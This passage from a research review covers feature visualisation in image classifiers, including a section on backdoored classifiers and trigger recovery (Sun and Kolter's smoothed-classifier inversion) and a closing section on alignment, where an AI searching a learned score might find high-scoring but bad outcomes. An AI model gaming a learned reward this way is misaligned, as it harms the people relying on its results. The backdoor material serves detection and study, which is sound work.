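A partial remedy is to use the smoothed network only to propose changes and to test them on the original. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the classifier's outputs. It had smoother activation functions, and its training included adversarial and blended images. They followed this network's gradient through a diffusion model and stopped only when the original classifier's prediction changed. They evaluated the method partly on synthetic images whose underlying variables they knew, and used it to make a classifier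 rely less on spurious cues.

The final check shows that the change is enough to alter the original classifier's decision, but not that the search would have found every important cue. If the imitation has lost a faint cue, its gradient won't point towards that cue, so the cue will never be tested on the original classifier.

### Planted cues in generated images

Generated images can show something missing from the photograph, which heat maps cannot. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows on photographs in which every sheep picture had a red square in the corner. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, the heat-map method Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep. It could not have marked the square, because the test photograph had none. Altering the photograph to raise the network's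 score for "sheep" could have added a red square.

Security research provides the best evidence that this works. An attacker can backdoor a classifier by training it to answer with a chosen class whenever an image contains a small pattern, called the trigger. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports a test on backdoored classifiers of pandas and airplanes, in which the trigger caused the answer "airplane". The method made each classifier robust without retraining by putting a denoiser in front of it and averaging its answers over noisy copies of the image. It then altered panda photographs until the answer changed. Most of the altered images contained patterns from the trigger, although the method had no information about what the trigger looked like.

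Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, developed this into a procedure that needs one clean photograph x. They average the classifier's probabilities over 40 noisy copies to get a smoothed version G, and look for a change p that minimises

−log G(x + p) for the target class, with ‖p‖ ≤ ε

The optimization starts from p = 0 and takes about 400 gradient steps, with no penalty to make the result look natural. The patterns it found closely resembled the real triggers, and adding them to other images fooled backdoored ImageNet classifiers nearly 100% of the time. When the target class had no trigger, adding the resulting pattern to other images had little effect.

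This answers much of the worry that smoothing replaces the model. The weights stay the same, and Sun and Kolter checked that the smoothed classifier still responded to the trigger over a reasonable range of noise. They also tested the patterns on other images, so the evidence that they match the trigger doesn't rest on appearance alone. They tried the method with and without a diffusion model as a denoiser. They didn't use a generative model to produce the images, because one trained without the trigger can't be expected to reproduce it.

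Triggers are unusually easy to find because the attacker makes them visible and reliable, and networks learn them very strongly. Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find, and even planted ones were hard to find in their study. They gave an ImageNet network 12 triggers. These were patches such as a smiley face, textures such as wood grain applied to the whole image, and ordinary objects such as a fork. The fork, for example, made the network answer "cicada". They then made pictures with nine methods and asked people to pick the right trigger from eight options.

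No method led to the right answer more than half the time on average, and no method worked for the textures. Feature visualisation with the Fourier basis was among the worst. Methods that used an image generator or searched for natural patches did better, probably because the triggers were recognisable things. All the pictures came from a standard network, so the study doesn't show whether smoothing its gradients would have helped.

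### The missing experiment

Few tests with a known answer use generated images. The closest ones that follow a smoothed classifier's gradient without a learned image prior are from 2020 and 2023. Apparently no one has compared plain gradient ascent on standard, noise-averaged and adversarially trained versions of a classifier with known cues.

BlockMNIST would be a simple first test. The null block's square appears in every training image but doesn't affect the decision. If ascent from noise produces a digit without the square, the picture shows what raises the output. If the square appears too, the picture contains something from the data that the network doesn't use to decide. The test would take little work because Shah and colleagues published the dataset and code.

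A fuller version could use photographs of sheep and cows with three additions:

- a bright red square on most of the sheep
- a blue square on half of the photographs in each class, which carries no information about the label
- a faint tint on most of the sheep, changing each pixel by 0.01 of its range, which is less than the 4/255 that adversarial training often allows.

The researchers would first add and remove each of these additions in real photographs to measure how much each network relies on it. They would then run the same ascent on every network, from the same starting images, and count how often each addition appears. Blue squares would suggest that the pictures reflect the data. If the standard network relied on the tint and the adversarially trained one did not, an untinted picture from the adversarially trained network would accurately show what that network uses, but not what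 the standard network uses. The noise-averaged version would show whether a picture can be readable without losing the faint cue.

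## Measurements comparing generated and natural images inside networks

Planting a cue requires control over the training data, but researchers can study an already trained network by comparing generated images with photographs. They measure how much each set of images varies and which hidden units it activates. In standard networks, images made from noise differ greatly from photographs on both measures. The way researchers made the images partly determines how much they can infer from these differences about what the network has learned.

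### How many directions the images span

Salvatore and colleagues, who followed the gradient from random noise until a class's probability passed 0.9, used the participation ratio to estimate how many independent directions the finished images vary in. They calculated it from up to a million images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, the ratio is

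d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two pixels that vary independently with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 2²/2 = 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 10²/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation is in one direction. If the two pixels are always equal, the variance in one direction is 0 and the ratio is 1.

Images can vary in many directions and still have a low ratio. For example, images with a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 3,071 others have a ratio of only 1.7. Photographs are a little like this, since broad areas of light and dark account for most of their variation. Salvatore and colleagues therefore added a second estimate of dimension, which doesn't weight directions by variance. It compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the set. The second distance is typically twice the first on a line, 7% larger in 10 dimensions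 and 0.14% larger in 500 dimensions. This estimate is too low when the true dimension is high, so the networks' figures in the last column are lower bounds.

| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | 10 | 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 | 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 250 | 150 |
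| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 412 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | 20 | 45 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so they instead raised the similarity between its encodings of the image and a caption to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The full-size counts were about the same for real captions and gibberish. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, the participation ratio was over 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class.

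They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower participation ratios, although they weren't trained for this. Nearly all the images still looked like noise, and the recognisable ones came only from the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the images was recognisable. In one with 60%, the dog and horse images were recognisable, with ratios of 307 and 289. In one with 71%, the horse, dog and deer images were recognisable, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

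This fits the idea that robust training removes sensitivity in directions that photographs don't vary in, but another measurement complicates it. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in their images overlapped with those in photographs only slightly more than expected by chance. Robust training had removed many directions, but those that remained were mostly not the ones in which photographs vary.

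### What the noise and the threshold contribute

A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because a finite sample is never perfectly even. The standard network's ratio of 3,060 is therefore almost the value expected without any gradient steps. Those steps changed the images very little in that network. The squared distance between the starting and finished images was close to zero, compared with 512 between two random noise images. In the networks with the lowest ratios, the squared distance between starting and finished images was about 600.

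Simple geometry links these distances to dimension. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. If a class occupied a flat, unlimited region with d dimensions, an image could match it in d directions at no cost, and the average squared distance to it would be

(3,072 − d)/6

The formula gives 2 for d = 3,060 and 470 for d = 250. Real regions are curved and bounded, but the formula shows why a class region that spans nearly every direction lies close to any starting image.

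This nearness is a real property of the standard network, but the participation ratio depends heavily on the starting images. Salvatore and colleagues also moved photographs of other classes towards "truck", and the distances were slightly shorter than from noise. They didn't report the participation ratio for this test. But photographs that have barely moved must still vary much as photographs do, so the ratio would probably have been far below 3,060 for the same network and class.

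Fort, Cubuk and colleagues had estimated the dimension without starting from noise in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022). They took a training photograph of a different class, picked some random directions, and let an optimiser change the photograph only in those directions. They reasoned that in three-dimensional space a random line usually crosses a plane but misses another line. More generally, two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. If changes in d random directions are enough to reach a class, its region should have about 3,072 − d dimensions.

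For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach a probability of 50% for any class, so every class's region had more than 3,000 dimensions. The noisy start therefore does not explain the large regions. But Fort and colleagues also found higher-dimensional regions in networks more robust to corrupted data, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found lower-dimensional regions in networks more robust to adversarial changes. The two results may be compatible, because the kinds of robustness and the methods differ. The random-direction method depends on how large the region looks from the starting photograph, which reflects its distance as well as its shape.

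The stopping rule also affects how varied the generated images are. With the two-pixel logit and its penalty, 2a − b − (a² + b²)/2, and a logit of 0 for the other class, the first class has a probability above 0.9 inside a disc of radius 0.78 around the peak at (2, −1). Images that start all around the disc and stop at its edge vary in two directions, but if they continue, they all end at the peak. Feature visualisation normally continues well past any such threshold, so a high count for images that stop early doesn't mean that finished visualisations would be equally varied.

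A threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for some networks than for others. Standard CIFAR-10 networks often give photographs a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks give correctly classified photographs about 0.6 to 0.7. Only the robust networks' images therefore had to score higher than most photographs. Dividing a standard network's logits by a constant would move its 0.9 threshold further from the noise without changing any decision. The participation ratio might then fall even though the network had become no more robust. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on photographs would be fairer.

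CLIP's threshold raises the same difficulty. Photographs typically have a similarity of about 0.3 with simple captions, and white noise has about 0.25. At the threshold of 0.6, the test covers images that score far higher than ordinary photographs.

### When noise is the right answer

As a picture of everything that a standard network confidently labels "cat", static is accurate, and a recognisable cat would be very unusual.

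The size of the space explains how this can be true of a network that classifies photographs well. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of 3,000 directions, its volume is 2³⁰⁰⁰ times as large, a 904-digit number. Random samples from the larger region would practically never land in the smaller one, however well the network performed there. Photographs occupy a tiny part of input space, so a method that samples in proportion to volume will return noise whether the network recognises cats by their ears or by the furniture around them.

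CLIP's images for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, but Fort and Whitaker produced recognisable pictures with CLIP models by adding up images at many scales. Both kinds of image can score highly, and which kind appears depends largely on the sampler. The high dimension of CLIP's regions therefore doesn't mean that CLIP lacks information about what bedrooms look like.

### Paths through Inception-V1

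A more direct way to ask whether a visualisation explains the treatment of photographs is to look at the hidden layers. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They tested this in Inception-V1, a standard ImageNet network, with ten visualisations for each of ten classes. For each layer they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced, and rescaled the average:

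similarity = (v − o) / (s − o)

Here v is the similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s is the similarity among photographs of the same class, and o is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If s is 0.5, o is 0.3 and v is 0.32, the similarity score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that the visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, while a score of 0 means that the visualisations resemble them no more than photographs of another class do.

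The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why the visualisations produce unusual activations. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other sets of photographs, one of new images from the ImageNet classes and one of only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class resembled one another more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, the visualisations may be much further from the training data than either set.

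This is good evidence that visualisations from this network don't reproduce its normal processing of photographs. It is weaker evidence that they show the wrong features, because the correlation is computed over every unit in a layer, including those with no effect on the class. Suppose most photographs of dogs show a lawn that the classifier ignores. A visualisation of a dog without a lawn would be more informative about the decision, but its similarity would be lower. Geirhos and colleagues point out the opposite failure. If a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass the test while misleading viewers about the unit. They present the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualisation.

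They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations look like almost anything while barely changing how it classifies photographs. They compared the paths only in a standard network, so it remains open whether smoother gradients would bring the paths closer together.

### Keeping the activations close to a photograph's

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the path comparison on images that start from a photograph instead of noise. The method changes a photograph x₀ to maximise

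f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the chosen output and h is the list of activations in an early hidden layer. It applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step. The second term penalises changes that make the network process the new image differently from the photograph.

With a moderate λ, the altered images followed paths like those of photographs of the class. On average, they resembled these photographs even more than the photographs resembled one another. This is possible because strengthening the features that a class shares can make an image more typical of it. With λ set to zero, the images drifted away from natural paths and resembled ordinary visualisations, so starting from a photograph was not enough to keep the activations natural.

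The penalty partly guarantees this success because it directly rewards similar activations in one layer. The agreement in later layers is more informative because it doesn't follow automatically. A very large λ kept the early layers similar but made the later ones less similar.

A natural path also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* alters a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" output, and parts of a bus appear even though the network had associated nothing in the original with a bus. The paper proposes showing changes only in areas that a separate heat map marks as important, so the explanation depends on the accuracy of that map.

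Realism alone may not produce natural activations either. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, used versions of Stable Diffusion to generate counterparts of real test images with similar content. The generated images produced different activations in a classifier's hidden layers, and lower image quality alone did not explain the difference. A sampler with a strong image prior may therefore produce pictures that look convincing to people but that the network still processes differently from photographs.

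### Scoring a visualisation by its activation

*IntActEval* (Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test and makes nearly the opposite recommendation. It compares five ways of following the gradient on seven types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The methods were plain gradient ascent, ascent with added Gaussian noise, ascent with random shifts and rotations, ascent with smoothing and other filters, and a combination of the last two.

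The target was the average activation of the last convolutional layer, rather than a class or a single unit. Each method ran for 250 steps, and its score was the area under the curve of activations recorded after every step. For example, if the activation rose from 0 to 1 to 3 in two steps, the area would be 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

Plain ascent and ascent with noise had the highest scores on all seven types of network. Ascent with noise came first on five and plain ascent on the other two. The combination of transformations and filters did worst overall. Gathers and colleagues concluded that the two noisiest methods were the most faithful, and suggested that the networks had learned noise as a feature.

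The ranking follows largely from how Gathers and colleagues define faithfulness. They call a visualisation faithful if it activates the target as strongly as possible, which is the goal of plain ascent. By design, the other methods give up some activation to rule out certain images. By the same reasoning, Gathers and colleagues regard highly activating photographs as less faithful than optimised images because the photographs activate the target less, even though photographs are the inputs the network is meant to handle.

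This measure can give the wrong picture a higher score, as the two-pixel logit 2a − b shows. Moving one unit along its gradient raises the logit by 2.24. A method that keeps the two pixels equal raises it by only 0.71 over the same distance, so its area is less than a third as large. But only the second method shows what the classifier responds to in natural images, where the two pixels are always equal.

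The good result for added noise may also come from very large pixel values, since large inputs can produce large activations whatever pattern they contain. The published update adds noise with σ = 0.5 at every step and doesn't clip the pixels. If σ is the standard deviation and nothing else shrinks the noise, it builds up to a standard deviation of about 8 per pixel after 250 steps, far beyond the range of ordinary images.

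Gathers and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in score between standard and adversarially trained networks. They therefore recommend plain ascent on robust networks, whose images look more plausible, to gain readability without losing faithfulness. The score can't support that conclusion, because activations in different networks are on different scales. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights that follow leaves every output unchanged but doubles the score. The results do show that common regularisers greatly reduce the activation a sampler reaches, so a tidy generated image may not be the input a network responds to most.

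### Stronger than a photograph

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts the activity a scanner would record across the cortex. The model, TRIBE v2, uses features that a separate video network extracts from the input. Neuroscientists already know roughly what several brain areas respond to, and this knowledge provides an independent standard for judging the pictures that gradient ascent produces. For example, the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects.

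The researchers raised the predicted activity of one area while lowering the average elsewhere. For the face area, all five random starts produced facial features such as eyes, noses and mouths. The method used no learned image prior, so the faces can't have come from an image generator. But it favoured coarse structure, and the published set includes one especially clear face that the researchers substituted for another result.

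| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image produced about four times as much predicted activity as the photograph. The comparison used only one photograph, and all the figures are model predictions, not brain measurements. Bladon and Bent interpret the image as an artificial extreme rather than a typical example of what the area responds to most strongly.

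The result also counts against using activation to rank visualisations, because the image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like. A colour version reached 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale one, but had a layer of fine texture over the face, which Bladon and Bent attribute to adversarial patterns. The pictures did show the kind of object the face area is known to respond to most strongly, even though no photograph they tested came close to the same predicted activity. Only a scan of people looking at the optimised image could settle whether it would also excite a real face area more than a photograph does.

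## Experiments with human observers

Experiments with people follow two main designs. In one, people study images made for a hidden unit and then predict how the unit responds to other images. This tests whether the images they studied are useful. In the other, people label images made by following a network's gradient, which tests whether people and the network agree about what the images show.

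### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1 and others that activated it least. They then showed two new photographs and asked which one also activated the unit strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time when the examples came from feature visualisation and 92% when they were photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. With only one example image, accuracy was 65% for a generated image and 73% for a photograph.

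The task favours photographs. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most will usually show birds, and so will the one the participant has to pick. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit detects birds will still give the right answer.

That shortcut is less useful in a task from Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Fifty people did the task with each type of help:

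| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with generated images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast would have scored 63%. The two researchers who ran the study also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Generated images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The photographs' earlier lead disappeared, perhaps because it had come partly from shared subjects such as birds. The second task was also harder overall, which may have hidden a difference.

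Both studies used a standard network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They recruited at least 63 people for each network. Generated images from the robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the standard one. Photographs helped far more than generated images, even for the robust network.

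The researchers also made the task slightly harder in experiments on two non-robust networks by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Observers' accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were generated images. This is unsurprising given Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about predicting a function from its highest point, because the examples show only the extreme of the unit's range.

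### What a correct guess is worth

People can also choose correctly in the two-photograph task by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which give almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy was still 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could still see the weakly activating examples and reject the photograph that resembled them.

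In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer scores higher once each network's own baseline is subtracted. Apparently no one has run this control on the robust ResNet-50, so part of its advantage over the standard ResNet-50 could also come from a higher baseline.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where it appeared. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but those features were the hardest to locate in new photographs. Everyone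 saw the MACO image together with the photographs, so the study doesn't show how much the MACO image contributed.

Two other studies tested newer visualisation methods. Fel reports an experiment with 174 people that compared methods including MACO. The choice of method significantly affected how often participants correctly predicted a unit's preference. The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class, so participants may have needed only to recognise the object in the picture. In a study of 58 people by Görgün and colleagues, VITAL's images did best on three tasks. Participants rated how well an image matched a word and how well it matched photographs that strongly activate a unit, and they described images in their own words. The task of matching images to photographs favours VITAL, which builds its images to match the activations of such photographs.

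A correct prediction doesn't prove that the person has found the feature the unit relies on, as the feather example shows. The occlusion task comes closest to testing this, because the right answer depends on how the network responds when part of the image is removed. But the occluding square covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224 image, which is often large enough to hide both a bird's head and its feathers.

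### Changing what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether image changes that alter a robust network's answer also alter a person's. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, trained on changes of up to 1, 3 or 10 units. They followed each network's gradient to change photographs by up to 30 units. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 units apart.

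People saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose one of nine animal categories. When the network trained at 3 units guided the changes away from the correct category, about 90% of answers at 30 units did not name the original animal. When it guided them towards a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. The disruption was similar at exposures from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

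Random changes of up to 30 units do not affect people's answers, but this is a weak comparison. A random change of 30 units is spread over so many pixels that it typically moves the image by only about 0.08 units in any one chosen direction, so it is very unlikely to produce a feature such as a beak. Two other controls are more informative. Changes of the same size guided by the standard network had almost no effect on people's answers, and blending in part of a photograph from the target category had almost none either. The robust network's gradient therefore contained information about what people recognise that both controls lacked.

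More robust training did not always increase the effect on people. The network trained at 3 units influenced them more than the one trained at 1, and it disrupted their answers more than the one trained at 10 for the same amount of change. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak at moderate robustness when they compared gradients with a diffusion model's score.

The agreement was also incomplete, since people needed about twice as much change to the image as a second robust network did before their answers were equally disrupted. The nine-way choice may also make the images seem more convincing than they were, because someone who sees only a vague wing will still choose "bird" from a list of nine animals. When the starting image was noise, people picked the target category 70% of the time, although for some categories the images often didn't look convincing.

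Following the gradient towards the correct class can make a photograph easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which photographs of animals were altered to raise a robust network's logit for the true class. People named the animals more accurately as the size of the allowed alteration grew, while ordinary adjustments to contrast and lighting didn't help. In a second experiment, people learned to tell apart moth species, skin lesions or tissue samples, starting with easy, strongly enhanced images that gradually became harder. On new, unaltered images, their accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than a control group's. For example, if chance is 25% and the control group scores 45%, a 50% gain means a score of 55%.

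The learners must have picked up something that also distinguishes the classes in real images. In one moth species, the enhancement enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. But the gain came from combining enhancement with selection of images by difficulty, and the network supplied both the enhancement and the difficulty estimates.

These experiments measure whether people and networks assign the same labels, not whether they use the same features to do so. If a person and a network both label an altered image of a dog as a bird, the person may have noticed a beak while the network responded to the texture of feathers. To learn which features affected the network's label, researchers would have to remove the beak and the feathers separately and test the network again.

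### Images that a network treats as the same

An image can also reveal what a network ignores. The two-pixel logit 2a − b is 1 both at the natural image (1, 1) and at (0, −1), which resembles no natural image. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such inputs model metamers. They started from noise and followed a gradient until the activations in one layer nearly matched those of a photograph. All later layers then nearly match too, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also recognise the metamer.

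About 20 people took part in each experiment and chose among 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from the early layers of standard networks, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for the last layers. Adversarial training made metamers from late layers significantly more recognisable in every version tested, though still less recognisable than photographs.

Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Kaur and colleagues did get recognisable images from a network trained on noise, but their noise was far stronger. Adding a smoothness penalty while making a standard network's metamers also helped people recognise them, but less than adversarial training did. Adversarial training therefore does more than remove fine static from the images.

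Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were was weak and not statistically significant. The two-pixel example suggests why. The gradient of (a + b)/2 lies along the line of natural images, but the function gives the same output at (1, 1) and (3, −1). A readable gradient shows which changes affect the output, but it doesn't limit how strange an image can become through changes that don't.

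Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers too, and their recognition rates closely tracked people's. Much of what each network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. Feather and colleagues caution that passing their test proves little, since a model that copies its input would pass.

### Images that divide robust networks

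Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) found large disagreements between people and robust networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks would label differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures from four networks, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture.

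On pictures designed to make two networks give different labels, each network agreed with 48.6% to 51.3% of people's answers. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' figures look worse than they are, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person chooses, so their scores must average about 50%. One network could still have matched people closely while the other three did worse, and in the researchers' simulations such a network scored about 86%. The results therefore show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others.

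Pictures designed to make other networks disagree provide a fairer test. Reznik and colleagues showed all 1,008 pictures to 17 additional robust networks. These networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

These findings are compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues reported, because their experiment required only that some of the features that change a robust network's answer also affect people's answers. Reznik and colleagues instead searched for pictures on which robust networks contradict each other, and these were often too far from any photograph for adversarial training to control the networks' answers. The type of training may also matter. The four networks had been trained to resist image changes with a limit on how much each pixel could change, and Gaziv and colleagues found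 that networks trained this way were significantly less effective at steering people's answers.

### What the results mean for AI alignment

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, see image classifiers as a small model of a larger risk. An AI system might learn from examples to score how good outcomes are, then search hard for high-scoring ones. This search could find outcomes that score highly without being good, much as gradient ascent on a classifier can find static that scores as a cat.

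*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, traces a disagreement about this to a 2018 exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles" in learned functions, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but get the wrong answer. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work.

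Davis, writing as a non-expert, tentatively reads the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that Christiano may be right. Davis reasons that if attacks on a robust network also change what people see, the network's boundaries between categories must be close to ours, at least around photographs.

A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, for example by making a network rely less on certain features. It also requires knowing in advance what kinds of change an attacker can make and what the correct answer is afterwards. For images, researchers assume that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat. There is no such rule for judging whether an unfamiliar outcome is good, and asking people about every case would be slow. People may also be an unreliable standard, and the commenter cited Gaziv and colleagues' result as evidence that human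 judgement has weak points too.

The figures for the four networks in the 2026 study partly support both sides. The smallest network, with 44.5 million parameters, classified 42.2% of photographs correctly under attack, while the two largest, with almost 200 million each, classified 60.1% and 62.3% correctly. This fits Christiano's point about capacity, although the smallest network also had a shorter training schedule. But even in the most robust network, attacks of the size it was trained to resist changed about a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones.

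The pictures on which the networks disagreed are more relevant to the commenter's objection. People labelled most of them consistently, so there was usually a clear human answer for the networks to match. But these pictures were not small alterations of training photographs, so adversarial training had not taught the networks how to classify them. Across the 17 further networks, neither size nor robustness was significantly related to agreement with people.
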